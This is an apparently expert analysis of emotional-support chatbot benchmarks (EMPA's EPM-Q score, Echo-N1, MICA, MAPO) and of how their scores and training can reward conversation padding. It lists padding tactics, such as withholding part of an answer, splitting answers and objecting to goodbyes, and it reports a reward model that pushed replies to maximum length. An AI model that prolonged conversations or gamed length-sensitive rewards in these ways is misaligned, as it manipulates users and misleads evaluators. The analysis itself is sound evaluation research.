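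De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75.4% of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, so the extra messages were not a sign of enjoyment. A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people retested the withheld-information reply and found that it raised curiosity but not enjoyment. The reply worked about as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

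These results weaken the argument that long-term measures will expose padding. Restraint and claims of need made people much more inclined to quit, as Zhou and colleagues would predict. But withholding information prolonged conversations the most and had no detectable effect on the intention to quit. The evidence on quitting is limited because participants reacted to only one exchange in an imaginary app, and people who encountered the same tactic repeatedly might tire of it.

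### Longer conversations as a result of training

Reinforcement learning can change conversation length through the way it assigns credit to earlier replies, even when the developer doesn't write farewells that discourage users from leaving or choose replies by whether users respond. *MAPO* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the *MICA* paper discussed earlier, describes a method that assesses each reply by both its immediate reward and its return, which is the sum of that reward and all later ones in the conversation.

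A reply's return depends on where it occurs in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that returns rose with the turn number, although immediate rewards showed no such trend. This can happen when rewards are negative. If a weak model makes the user feel slightly worse on each of ten turns and gets −1 each time, its first reply has a return of −10 and its last a return of −1. The last reply looks much better only because fewer bad turns follow it. With a reward of +1 per turn, the first reply would look best.

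MAPO corrects for this by comparing returns only at the same turn number. It generates several conversations from the same starting point and calculates

Aₜ = (Rₜ − μₜ) / σₜ,

where Rₜ is a reply's return at turn t, and μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns at that turn across the conversations. It leaves out turns beyond the end of the shortest conversation. It then averages this value with a second one, which compares the reply's immediate reward with the rewards for all turns in the batch.

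This correction removes the effect of a reply's position, but longer conversations can still have an advantage. At turn 3, the method may compare a conversation that will last 10 turns with one that will last 30. If every turn earned a positive reward, the longer one would usually have the higher return, and training would favor the replies that led to it.

MAPO's reward gives a system less incentive to prolong conversations because it is based on the change in how far the user is from having their emotional needs met. Without discounting, turns that don't change this distance add nothing to the return.

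Conversations became longer as returns gained weight in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eleven weights on returns and tested each setting five times on EMPA's 30 cases. Conversations averaged 26.9 turns with no weight on returns and 32.3 with all the weight on them. The number of cases passed differed little between these two settings (8.0 and 8.4) and was highest at intermediate weights (9.0 with equal weighting).

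EMPA ends a conversation early if the user's emotional state gets worse for five turns in a row, so conversations can become longer because the model makes fewer serious mistakes. That can't fully explain the trend, because Zhang and colleagues found that conversations also became longer among the cases the model passed. They consider this desirable because emotional support, they argue, often requires sustained interaction rather than a quick ending. They may be right, but the added turns did not clearly lead to more passes.

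*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, described earlier, comes closer to directly demonstrating length gaming through training, because whether its models prolonged conversations depended on which reward they received.

### Recognizing padding in a transcript

A system can prolong a conversation in several ways:

- It ends a complete answer with another question or an offer of further help.
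- It asks for clarification that it doesn't need.
- It withholds part of an answer, or announces that there is more to say.
- It splits one answer over several turns, for example by giving a recipe's ingredients and waiting for the user to ask for the method.
- It repeats reassurance that the user has already accepted.
- It introduces a new topic, a game or a quiz when the conversation is coming to an end.
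- It objects when the user says goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues' experiments provide direct evidence for two of these behaviors, announcing that there is more to say and objecting to a goodbye. The evidence for games and bland clarifying questions comes mainly from developers' and organizers' accounts. Split answers and repeated reassurance are predictions based on how a running total adds up, and the studies above didn't measure their effects.

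Each of these behaviors can help the user rather than pad the conversation. A doctor asks questions before giving advice, a nervous cook may prefer one step at a time, and someone in distress may need to hear the same reassurance twice. A judge has to consider whether the user needed the turn, which is hard to tell from a single reply.

A transcript doesn't show why a system prolonged a conversation. The 2017 Alexa Prize teams added games deliberately. At Chai, the reward model selected replies that would prolong conversations, so nobody had to write them. A system that was never rewarded for length may also misunderstand why the user is upset, offer advice too early and need six more turns to recover.

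Separating these causes requires changing the reward while keeping the model and users the same, as Irvine and colleagues did in their experiments. A leaderboard doesn't do this. When a general-purpose model takes many turns on EMPA, slowness is the simplest explanation unless there is evidence that its developers trained or selected it for a score that rises with length.

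## How EPM-Q combines totals with per-turn averages

EPM-Q adds together totals that can grow with the number of turns and averages that divide by that number. NatureSelect, a start-up that develops AI companions, built the score to test its own model. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare that model with five others. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed formulas and a longer leaderboard.

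EPM-Q borrows an idea from physics. It treats a user's distress as resistance and each reply as a push, which counts only to the extent that it goes in the direction the user needs.

### The starting deficit

EMPA describes the user's state on three axes: cognitive (feeling understood), affective (having one's feelings recognized) and proactive (feeling able to act). On each axis, zero means the need is met and a negative number means there is a deficit.

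Before the conversation starts, the judge reads a character card for the simulated user and rates nine indicators, three per axis, from 0 to 3. Each level subtracts 2 points for four of the indicators and 3 points for the three that measure how much the user cares about each axis. It subtracts 4 points for the remaining two, which measure how deeply the user buries their emotions and how far the problem touches their core values. The largest possible deficit is 21 points on the cognitive axis and 27 on each of the other two.

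The three numbers form a vector P₀ = (c₀, a₀, p₀), and its length is the user's initial distance from zero:

r₀ = √(c₀² + a₀² + p₀²).

Across the full pool of scenarios, r₀ averages 32.3 with a standard deviation of 4.5. The 30 test cases lean towards the harder end.

### Scoring a reply

The judge rates progress and regression separately on each axis, quoting evidence from the reply, and a fixed key turns the levels into points.

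| Axis | Progress, level 1 | Progress, level 2 | Regression, level 1 | Regression, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | +1 | +3 | −2 | −4 |
| Affective | +1 | +3 | −2 | −5 |
| Proactive | +1 | +3 | −2 | −5 |

On the affective axis, for example, level 1 progress means acknowledging a feeling the user has expressed, and level 2 means recognizing one they haven't. A reply can earn both progress and regression. If it recognizes an unexpressed feeling but responds with a stock phrase, it might get 3 for progress and lose 2 for regression, for a net score of 1.

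Zhang and colleagues give level 2 progress more than twice as many points as level 1 because it changes how the user sees the problem or feels about it. They subtract more points for regression than they add for progress because a bad reply damages the trust that later replies depend on.

The points on the three axes form the reply's action vector v(t), which moves the user's state:

P(t) = P(t−1) + v(t).

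The software can also judge several turns at once, but the formulas below assume that it judges every turn.

*MICA* includes a 12-turn example in which the user is delighted to have learned to parallel park. The judge gave (1, 1, 1) to every reply except the tenth, which called the user's hard-won driving licence a medal and got (1, 3, 3).

### Effective work

The direction the user needs is the straight line from their current state to zero. Effective work is the part of the reply's movement that lies along that line (its projection):

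ΔE(t) = v(t) · u(t), where u(t) = −P(t−1) / ‖P(t−1)‖.

The bars denote a vector's length, so u(t) has length 1. If a user's whole deficit is affective, a reply that scores 3 on only the proactive axis contributes no effective work, while one that scores 1 on the affective axis contributes 1 point.

The definitions allow an axis to go past zero. Suppose the user's state is (5, −10, −10), with the cognitive axis past zero at 5. The line back to zero runs downwards on that axis, so a further cognitive gain of 1 counts as −⅓ of a point of work, and a misunderstanding that lowers the user's cognitive value by 2 counts as +⅔.

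### When the dialogue ends

A dialogue succeeds when its total work exceeds a threshold and either the user's distance from zero is small enough or the replies have on average pointed closely enough in the right direction. The direction condition lets a model succeed with a user who remains distressed. Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping someone company through deep trauma is worth something even if the trauma doesn't go away. Neither paper gives numbers for the thresholds.

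The software ends the dialogue as soon as it detects success. The dialogue also ends after five turns in a row that leave the user worse off, after 45 turns in total, or when the director, a separate model that steers the simulated user, stops it. Dialogues in *Echo-N1* lasted 12 to 45 turns.

These rules limit length gaming because a model can't collect points after it succeeds. It can only lengthen the dialogue by succeeding later. But the work threshold is a total, so a model that does a little work per turn can reach it by taking more turns.

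### Nine indices and their weights

EPM-Q combines nine indices in three groups. T is the number of turns in the dialogue.

| Group | Index | Formula | Weight in EPM-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Distance improvement | 50 × (1 + (r₀ − ‖P(T)‖) / r₀) | 13.3% |
| Outcome | Total work, E_total = sum of ΔE(t) | 100 × E_total / r₀ | 13.3% |
| Outcome | Net score, S_net = sum of all points on all axes | 100 × S_net / (1.2 × r₀) | 13.3% |
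| Efficiency | Density, ρ = E_total / T | 100 × ρ / 3.464 | 6.7% |
| Efficiency | Average projection, S_proj = mean of ΔE(t) | 100 × S_proj / 3.464 | 6.7% |
| Efficiency | Tortuosity, τ = path length / straight-line distance from start to end | 50 × (3 − τ) | 6.7% |
| Stability | Share of turns with positive work | 100 × share | 13.3% |
| Stability | Alignment, the mean cosine of the angle between v(t) and u(t) | 50 × (1 + mean cosine) | 13.3% |
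| Stability | Average penalty per turn | 100 × (3 − penalty) / 3 | 13.3% |

The two totals and the two per-turn measures can't fall below 0, but they have no upper limit. The other five indices stay between 0 and 100. The software averages each index over the test cases, takes the plain mean of the three indices in each group, and then calculates

EPM-Q = 0.4 × Outcome + 0.2 × Efficiency + 0.4 × Stability.

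Whether the dialogue succeeded doesn't enter this formula. Success affects EPM-Q only by ending the conversation.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang and colleagues give efficiency the smallest weight because they expect serious problems to take many turns and worry that rewarding speed would produce impatient, preachy replies. Their concern is reasonable, but this choice also puts less weight on the measures that discourage padding. They recommend adjusting the weights to the application, with a high weight on outcome and positive energy for long-term companionship, where longer use also brings developers more revenue.

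Two of the three efficiency measures, average projection and density, are the same quantity. Both add up the work of each turn and divide by the number of turns, T. In the published figures, however, average projection is 5–8% lower than density among the top nine models. Dividing by T + 1 instead of T would produce a gap of about that size in dialogues of 12 to 20 turns, so the software may count the starting state as an extra turn.

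The two versions of work per turn have a combined weight of 13.3%, the same as total work. S_net also has a weight of 13.3%, but no index divides it by the number of turns.

### A three-turn example

Suppose a user starts with deficits of 2, 6 and 9, so P₀ = (−2, −6, −9) and r₀ = 11. This case is much easier than the benchmark's, but it keeps the numbers small. The model consoles and encourages the user very well in all three turns. In the second, it also ignores the user's main point and loses 2 cognitive points for it.

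| Turn | Action vector v | State after the turn | Distance from zero | Distance closed | Work ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (−2, −6, −9) | 11 | | |
| 1 | (0, 3, 3) | (−2, −3, −6) | 7 | 4 | 4.09 |
| 2 | (−2, 3, 3) | (−4, 0, −3) | 5 | 2 | 3.29 |
| 3 | (0, 3, 3) | (−4, 3, 0) | 5 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 9.18 |

For the first turn, the direction towards zero is (2, 6, 9)/11, so the work is (0×2 + 3×6 + 3×9)/11 = 4.09. In the third turn, the model keeps consoling a user who no longer needs it. The affective axis goes 3 points past zero, which cancels the benefit of closing the proactive deficit, so the distance stays at 5. The turn still earns 1.80 points of work and 6 points of S_net.

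The nine indices follow from these figures:

| Index | Raw value | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance improvement | 6/11 = 0.545 | 77.3 |
| Total work | 9.18 | 83.4 |
| Net score | 16 | 121.2 |
| Density | 3.06 | 88.3 |
| Average projection | 3.06 | 88.3 |
| Tortuosity | 13.18/12.88 = 1.02 | 98.9 |
| Share of turns with positive work | 3 of 3 | 100 |
| Alignment | 0.70 | 84.8 |
| Average penalty | 2/3 = 0.67 | 77.8 |

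The group scores are 94.0 for outcome, 91.8 for efficiency and 87.5 for stability, and EPM-Q is 91.0. The penalty figure is based on the assumption that the software averages the points deducted per turn.

The distance index is also uncertain. The formula gives 50 to a conversation that changes nothing, but Zhang and colleagues describe one weak model's average improvement as near zero, and its published index is 2.6. The software may therefore give 0 for no improvement, which would make the example's distance index 54.5 and its EPM-Q 87.9.

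### The argument that density prevents length gaming

Zhang and colleagues recognize that a model could raise its total work by talking for longer. They respond with what they call a "Regularization Proof", which states that density is inversely proportional to the number of turns, so a model that stretches the conversation without keeping up its intensity "will incur a proportional penalty" in the density index.

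Suppose a model does 1 point of work in each of ten turns and then continues for another ten. The result depends on how much work it does in the extra turns.

| Work in each extra turn | Total work after 20 turns | Density after 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 1.25 |

Before the extra turns, the total was 10 and density was 1. Density is inversely proportional to length only if the total stays fixed, as in the first row. In general, adding k turns that each do e points of work changes density from E/T to

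(E + ke) / (T + k),

which is a weighted average of the old density and e. Density therefore falls only if the extra turns do less work than the earlier ones did on average.

The argument holds for empty turns, which add nothing to total work and lower density, so a model loses by including them on these two measures. The argument is also correct that weaker turns lower density.

Doubling a conversation's length at constant intensity doubles total work but leaves density, the per-turn average, unchanged. The average therefore doesn't penalize a model for adding replies that are as mediocre as its earlier ones.

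It also doesn't show that weaker turns lower EPM-Q. In the second row, total work rises by half and density falls by a quarter, and the net effect on EPM-Q depends on the weights and scales of all nine indices. The penalty is also limited, because density can't fall below e. The formula for total work sets no limit on how much it can rise, although the dialogue can't continue beyond 45 turns.

### Total work stays close to real progress

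In practice, a model can't keep adding to total work indefinitely, because the work in each turn depends on the user's state. Let r be the distance from zero before a reply and s the length of the reply's sideways movement, at right angles to the line towards zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new distance is

√((r − ΔE)² + s²),

which is at least r − ΔE. The work in a turn is therefore at least the distance closed in that turn. Adding up the turns, with the intermediate distances cancelling as in any telescoping sum, gives

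E_total ≥ r₀ − ‖P(T)‖.

The two sides are equal if every reply moves straight towards zero without passing it. Total work exceeds the distance closed only when replies move sideways or overshoot zero. In the example, the whole difference between 9.18 and 6 comes from sideways movement.

Suppose a model alternately helps with one need and neglects another, so that the user goes back and forth between (−21, −20, 0) and (−20, −21, 0). The user stays at a distance of 29 from zero and makes no progress, but each turn adds 1/29, or about 0.03, points of work. Forty such turns would add only 1.4 points. The same alternation between (−4, −3, 0) and (−3, −4, 0) adds 0.2 points per turn. Sideways movement therefore adds little while the user is far from zero and more when they are close, if the dialogue hasn't already ended in success.

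If ten turns close 10 points of a 33-point deficit and the next ten close another 10, total work doubles because the user has improved twice as much, and a good benchmark should reward that. Density then serves to distinguish a model that resolves the problem in 12 turns from one that takes 36 to do about the same total work, rather than to prevent length gaming.

*MICA* uses the distance closed in each turn as its training reward, which leaves no such excess. In the three-turn example, the rewards would be 4, 2 and 0.

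### The net score has no ceiling

S_net adds up all the points on all the axes without asking whether the user still needs them. Because each action vector is the change in state, the sum equals the net movement on the three axes:

S_net = (c_T − c₀) + (a_T − a₀) + (p_T − p₀),

where c_T, a_T and p_T are the final values. In the example, this is −2 + 9 + 9 = 16. The sum telescopes, but the state has no maximum, so S_net can keep rising after an axis passes zero.

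Suppose a user starts at (−9, −12, −20), a distance of 25, and every reply gets (1, 1, 1), the most common result in the *MICA* dialogue. The cognitive axis reaches zero at turn 9 and the affective axis at turn 12. If the dialogue hasn't yet met the conditions for success, it can go on like this:

| | After turn 12 | After turn 16 |
|---|---|---|
| State | (3, 0, −8) | (7, 4, −4) |
| Distance from zero | 8.5 | 9.0 |
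| Total work | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Density index | 40.8 | 31.0 |
| S_net | 36 | 48 |
| S_net index | 120 | 160 |

Over these four turns, the user ends up slightly further from zero and total work barely changes, but the S_net index rises by 40. Density falls by about 10 because the turns do almost no work, so this penalty doesn't depend on how much S_net they add.

An S_net index can exceed 100 without overshoot. If all three axes end exactly at zero, S_net is the sum of the initial deficits, which ranges from r₀, when the whole deficit is on one axis, to √3 × r₀, when the three are equal. Zhang and colleagues divide by 1.2 × r₀ as a compromise, so a perfectly resolved case can have an index from 83 to 144. Two models that perfectly resolve the same cases would get the same S_net index, but a model tested on cases with more evenly spread deficits would get a higher one.

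A score above 144, however, requires at least one axis to have ended past zero. The Echo-N1 model averaged 145.6 over the 30 cases, so under the published formula this happened in at least one case. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding in *Echo-N1* that the model made progress on the cognitive axis while most of its dialogues remained in deficit on the affective one.

### A maximum that models can exceed

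The efficiency formulas divide by 3.464, which Zhang and colleagues call the theoretical maximum intensity of a turn. They derive it from a limit of 2 points per axis, since √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.464. But 2 is the highest progress *level*, and the scoring key gives that level 3 points. A reply with the highest progress on every axis therefore has an intensity of √(3² + 3² + 3²) = 5.196, so the density index can reach 150.

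Judges do award such scores. In the replies Zhang and colleagues selected for one test of the metric, the work in a single turn reached 5.19, almost exactly the maximum under the key. The highest density index on the leaderboard is 139, which would be impossible if 3.464 were the real limit.

The mismatch, which appears to be a mistake, multiplies every density index by the same factor, so it doesn't change how models rank on density. But it changes the balance within EPM-Q by increasing the penalty for weak turns. Dividing by 3.464 instead of 5.196 makes the density and projection indices 1.5 times as large, so a model loses 1.5 times as many points for the same drop in intensity.

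The scale also depends on which model acts as judge. In *MICA*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other judges rated the same replies. Their action vectors pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.78 and 0.88, but the sizes of their scores were less consistent. MiniMax-M2.5 gave higher rewards than the other two judges used in training. If one judge gives (1, 1, 1) on every turn and another gives (1, 1, 0), S_net differs by 12 points after 12 turns and by 45 after 45.

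## Whether the per-turn penalty outweighs the gain from extra turns

An extra turn that does some work, but less than the average turn so far, raises a model's total work and lowers its density. EPM-Q counts both, so the score can move either way. The break-even turn is one that does just enough work to leave the score unchanged.

### The break-even formula

Take a composite score made of one total and one average, aS + bS/T, where S is the total work after T turns. The constants a and b are the points the composite gives for each unit of the total and of the average. Adding a turn that does d points of work changes the composite by

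ad + b(d − ρ)/(T + 1),

where ρ = S/T is the average work per turn so far. The first term is the gain from a larger total. The second is the penalty, which is negative if the new turn is weaker than average. The turn pays if

d > ρ × b / (a(T + 1) + b).

The fraction on the right is always below 1, so a turn as good as the average always produces a net gain. The fraction also shrinks as T grows, because one weak turn barely changes the average of a long conversation but adds as much to the total as it would in a short one. The penalty is therefore weakest in the conversations that are already longest.

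Neither of the papers that define EPM-Q calculates a break-even turn. The figures here apply the formula to the published weights and hold the other indices fixed. Total work and work per turn carry equal weight, so b/a = r₀/3.464. For a scenario of average difficulty, with r₀ = 32.3, that ratio is 9.3. After 20 turns, the next turn raises EPM-Q if its work exceeds 9.3/(21 + 9.3), or 31%, of the average per turn so far. For a model that has averaged 1.3 points of work per turn, that threshold is 0.4 points.

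The net score, S_net, lowers the break-even point further. If a turn adds 1.2 points of net score for each point of work, the S_net index rises at the same rate as the total-work index. This doubles a and lowers the break-even point to 18% of the average turn, or 0.24 points of work.

A run of weak turns can raise the score even if the first one lowers it. With k extra turns of equal strength, T + k replaces T + 1 in the formula. Suppose the model continues for 20 more turns at a quarter of its previous average. If we count only total work and work per turn, the first of these turns lowers EPM-Q slightly, but all 20 together raise it by 0.8 points.

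If a model instead spreads the same work over more turns, the penalty applies in full. Doing 30 points of work in 40 turns rather than 20 would lower EPM-Q by 2.9 points if S_net doesn't rise.

### Longer dialogues and higher net scores

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang and colleagues list the length and result of every test dialogue, so the models' scores can be compared with the lengths of their dialogues. The table gives averages over the 30 cases. The net score per turn is approximate because it uses the average r₀ of 32.3 for every case.

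| Model | Turns per dialogue | Successes | S_net index | Net score per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 17.3 | 29 | 121.3 | 2.7 |
| Kimi k2 | 20.2 | 27 | 123.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.2 | 28 | 124.2 | 2.2 |
| Echo-N1 | 31.6 | 17 | 145.6 | 1.8 |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 25.4 | 4 | 46.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 14.9 | 0 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

Among the first four models, the S_net index rises with dialogue length while the net score per turn falls. Echo-N1 has the highest total and the lowest average of the four, the same reversal as with models A and B earlier. It also succeeded in far fewer cases. All the models faced the same 30 cases, so its dialogues can't have been longer because its cases were harder.

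The pattern depends heavily on Echo-N1, though. The other three models are within 3 index points of one another, which amounts to 0.4 points of EPM-Q. Four models would also fall into the same order by chance one time in 24.

Doubao's dialogues were longer than Gemini's, but its S_net index was just over a third of Gemini's. 37% of Doubao's turns did positive work, compared with 68% of Echo-N1's. Extra turns raise a score in proportion to what a typical turn earns, so they help a mediocre model much more than a bad one. Qwen 3 32B had the shortest dialogues because it failed quickly, in 17 cases after 12 turns.

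Echo-N1's success count is uncertain. The case table shows 17, but the paper's text gives 14, or 46.7%. The table and text agree on four for Doubao. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a smaller mismatch, with 28 successes in the table and 27 in *MICA*. Echo-N1 is well behind the three models above it on either count.

### The turn counts don't fit the published divisor

The turn counts also let readers check the density index. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total-work index of 90.1 corresponds to about 29 points of work over 22.2 turns, or 1.31 per turn. Dividing that by the stated maximum of 3.464 would give a density index of 38, but the published figure is 65.5, close to the 66 that results from dividing by 2.

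The same calculation gives divisors between 1.9 and 2.0 for Qwen 3 235B, Kimi k2 and Echo-N1. This is rough because it divides one average by another, while the software averages the density of each dialogue. Allowing for the spread of dialogue lengths raises the estimate to about 2.2 for Gemini and Qwen, still well below 3.464.

If the divisor is 3.464, the scores of Claude 4.6 Opus, the top model in *EMPA*, imply dialogues of about 8 turns, but no dialogue in *Echo-N1* ended before turn 12. If the divisor is 2, they imply about 14 turns. Zhang and colleagues derive 3.464 from a supposed limit of 2 points per axis, so the software may divide by that 2 instead.

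A smaller divisor gives density more influence and makes the penalty stronger. The table shows the break-even turn as a percentage of the average turn so far, for each divisor.

| Turns so far | Divisor 3.464, only total work gains | Divisor 3.464, S_net gains in step | Divisor 2, only total work gains | Divisor 2, S_net gains in step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 42% | 26% | 55% | 38% |
| 20 | 31% | 18% | 43% | 28% |
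| 30 | 23% | 13% | 34% | 21% |
| 44 | 17% | 9% | 26% | 15% |

The true penalty is therefore probably stronger than the published formula implies, but turns well below average still raise the score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro after 22 turns, the break-even turn in the last column amounts to about 0.34 points of work. A reply that only acknowledges a feeling the user has already expressed contributes 0.58 points if the user's three deficits are equal.

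The benchmark isn't necessarily wrong to reward a turn in which, by its own measure, the user makes only a little progress. Someone in distress may well prefer slow help to none. The low threshold for reward is harder to defend when the extra turns do nothing for the user.

#### When the user makes no progress

The break-even formula holds the other indices fixed, but a real turn changes them too. In the earlier example, a user starts at (−9, −12, −20) and gains one point on every axis in every turn. The user is slightly further from zero after turn 16 than after turn 12.

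| Index | Effect of turns 13 to 16 on EPM-Q |
|---|---|
| Net score | +5.3 |
| Density and average projection | −1.3 with a divisor of 3.464, −2.3 with 2 |
| Share of turns with positive work | −1.7 |
| Alignment | −1.3 |
| All others | about 0 |
| Total | +1.0 with a divisor of 3.464, +0.1 with 2 |

With the published divisor, four turns that left the user no better off raise EPM-Q by a point. With a divisor of 2, the gain and the losses almost cancel. With either divisor, the two stability indices together lower the score more than density and average projection do, so most of the penalty for these turns comes from outside the efficiency group.

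### The same comparison on the longer leaderboard

*EMPA* gives scores for more models but not their turn counts, which we can estimate by dividing a model's total work by its work per turn, using a divisor of 2. For the three leading models with known counts, the estimates are within one turn of the true average. The table lists the nine models that scored above 75.

| Model | Estimated turns | Total-work index | S_net index | EPM-Q |
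|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 14 | 117.6 | 122.0 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 15 | 100.3 | 113.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 95.5 | 113.4 | 97.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 17 | 91.7 | 121.3 | 89.6 |
| Kimi k2 | 19 | 86.6 | 123.2 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22 | 78.8 | 119.7 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 90.1 | 124.2 | 90.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 83.3 | 128.3 | 85.1 |
| Seed 2.0 | 25 | 87.2 | 134.2 | 87.6 |

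The net score, S_net, again tends to rise with length (rank correlation 0.75), while total work tends to fall (−0.78). Zhang and colleagues introduced density to stop models from inflating total work, but in their results the models that talked longest did less work in total. Unlike total work, S_net isn't constrained to stay close to the user's real progress.

Nine models are a small sample, and neither correlation shows what causes what. Weak replies probably make dialogues longer, since a dialogue ends as soon as the model succeeds. The results can't show what would happen if the same model deliberately took more turns.

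S_net also has little effect on the ranking. Recalculating the outcome score as the average of distance improvement and total work alone leaves the first 13 of the 16 models in the same order and swaps only the 14th and 15th. Seed 2.0 comes closest to losing a place, as its lead over Kimi k2 shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.2. On this leaderboard, then, length has inflated some models' scores but has had little effect on their order.

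### How Echo-N1 gained and lost points

Echo-N1's S_net index is 77.5 points higher than its total-work index, which adds 10.3 points to its EPM-Q score. Without that difference, it would have scored 62.2 instead of 72.6. Some of the difference is normal, because S_net is higher than total work for every model on both leaderboards. For Qwen 3 235B, Kimi k2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference adds 4 to 5 points, about half as much as for Echo-N1.

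A comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much of that benefit the penalty takes back.

| Part of EPM-Q | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Echo-N1 | Effect on Echo-N1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance improvement | 92.6 | 69.8 | −3.0 |
| Total work | 90.1 | 68.1 | −2.9 |
| Net score | 124.2 | 145.6 | +2.9 |
| Density and average projection (mean) | 63.8 | 34.9 | −3.9 |
| Tortuosity | 81.4 | 33.9 | −3.2 |
| Stability (mean of three indices) | 89.7 | 69.7 | −8.0 |
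| EPM-Q | 90.7 | 72.6 | −18.2 |

Echo-N1's per-turn penalty outweighs its net-score gain by only about a point. It gains 2.9 points on the net score and loses 7.0 on efficiency, but about 3.9 of that loss comes from the two per-turn measures and the rest from its winding path. Echo-N1 finishes fourth of six, 13.6 points behind Kimi k2 and 42 ahead of Doubao, so neither effect changes its rank.

S_net matters more for what the results seem to show about Echo-N1. Zhang and colleagues cite its outcome score of 94.5, close to the leaders' 99 to 102, as evidence that their training is extremely effective at achieving final results. Without S_net, Echo-N1 would score 68.9, which fits better with its success rate of about half, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 91.4 and Kimi k2 87.0. Echo-N1 did far better than Qwen 3 32B, the model it was built from, but its outcome score is close to the leaders'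 because of S_net, the one index that rises with length.

#### No sign of deliberate length gaming

Nothing suggests that Zhang and colleagues trained Echo-N1 to prolong conversations. They gave it prewritten histories and rewarded a single reply to each, so no reward could come from later turns. The long test dialogues more likely result from slow progress. Nine of the 30 ran to the 45-turn limit without success, and these made up 43% of all Echo-N1's turns. Even its successful dialogues averaged 27 turns, compared with 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for Qwen 3 235B.

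The team did run into length gaming within single replies. One candidate reward model, based on WorldPM, had learned from examples in which the better answer was usually longer. Training with it quickly pushed replies to the maximum permitted length, whatever their quality. The team got steadier results from a reward model that reasons about whether a reply is better than a reference answer. This kind of failure increases the number of words per reply but wouldn't necessarily affect the number of turns.

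*MICA* does train on whole dialogues and shows another gap between EPM-Q and success. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed 8.7 of the 30 cases on average and scored 58.2 on EPM-Q. The larger Qwen3-14B, without that training, passed 12 and scored 53.5. Length may contribute, since the earlier version of the paper reported test dialogues of 27 to 32 turns for the trained 7B model. But EPM-Q doesn't count success, so the trained model could also have scored higher by doing better in the cases it failed. Training didn't directly reward 30-turn dialogues either, because *MICA* ended its training dialogues after 15 turns.

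The scores also depend on the test setup. *Echo-N1* reports a score of 14.8 and no successes for Qwen 3 32B, while *MICA* reports 68.9 and 19 successes for the untrained Qwen3-32B. Differences in prompts or settings might explain the gap, which is larger than any effect of length estimated here. Comparing models within one paper is therefore safer than comparing them across papers.

### Seed 2.0: a case where the penalty works

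Seed 2.0 ties with Gemini 3 Pro Preview for second place on outcome, at 104.1, but ranks sixth overall. In *EMPA*, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower overall rank to its efficiency score of 59.8, compared with 103.5 for Gemini 3. Efficiency accounts for 8.7 of the 12.1 points between the two models, and lower stability for the other 3.4.

Seed 2.0 ties with Gemini 3 on outcome only because its net-score index (S_net) is 20 points higher, which offsets its lower distance improvement and total work. That advantage is worth 2.7 points of EPM-Q, less than the 7.1 points Seed 2.0 loses on the two per-turn measures. Without S_net, Seed 2.0 would rank sixth on outcome, as it does on the composite.

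Efficiency explains less of Seed 2.0's fall in rank than of its fall in points. If EPM-Q ignored efficiency and counted outcome and stability equally, Seed 2.0 would be fifth. Stability drops it behind GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and efficiency drops it only one more place, behind Qwen 3 235B.

Seed 2.0 can still gain from continuing, even though it loses to faster models. At about 25 turns, with a divisor of 2 and S_net rising in step, an extra turn needs to score only 24% of the model's average to break even. Seed 2.0's low average hurts it on a leaderboard, which compares whole dialogues by different models. The penalty is much weaker when a developer is deciding whether Seed 2.0 should take one more turn, because that average is already low.

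### The "safe stagnation" explanation

Zhang and colleagues interpret Seed 2.0's result as a side effect of safety training. They argue that models trained to avoid risk fall back on soothing replies, which rarely do harm but don't help the user make progress. The conversation then gets stuck in what they call validation loops, where the model keeps confirming the user's feelings. They call this safe stagnation and distinguish it from explicit failure, in which a model says something harmful or badly out of tune with the user. They recommend stricter safety training for explicit failure, and looser constraints for stagnation so that models can take more risks.

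A system can pad a conversation by repeating reassurances, which could plausibly explain length inflation even when length itself isn't rewarded. A cautious model could collect a point or two on every turn just by saying harmless, mildly helpful things.

The evidence for the explanation is mixed. Plots of the users' emotional states show many paths going back and forth in the middle of the affective axis. But Seed 2.0's distance-improvement index is 90.9, so on average its users did progress, though slowly, and ended much closer to zero than they began.

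Zhang and colleagues also grouped six models as "Safe Stagnators", including Qwen 3 235B, Kimi k2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three have the same scores in both papers, so the case table probably describes the same dialogues. Only five of their 90 dialogues ran out of turns. Qwen 3 235B succeeded in 29 of 30 cases in an average of 17 turns, so the label fits it poorly.

Echo-N1, which its developers trained for empathy and humanlike conversation, had slower dialogues than any of these three and also timed out nine times. Caution may be one cause of slow progress, and poor judgment about what the user needs may be another. Testing this would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in their safety training, and no one made that comparison.

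### The case for a low efficiency weight

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang and colleagues chose the 20% weight because they worried that rewarding speed would produce impatient, preachy replies. They nevertheless suggest a high efficiency weight for counseling focused on a specific task, and an emphasis on stability in a crisis.

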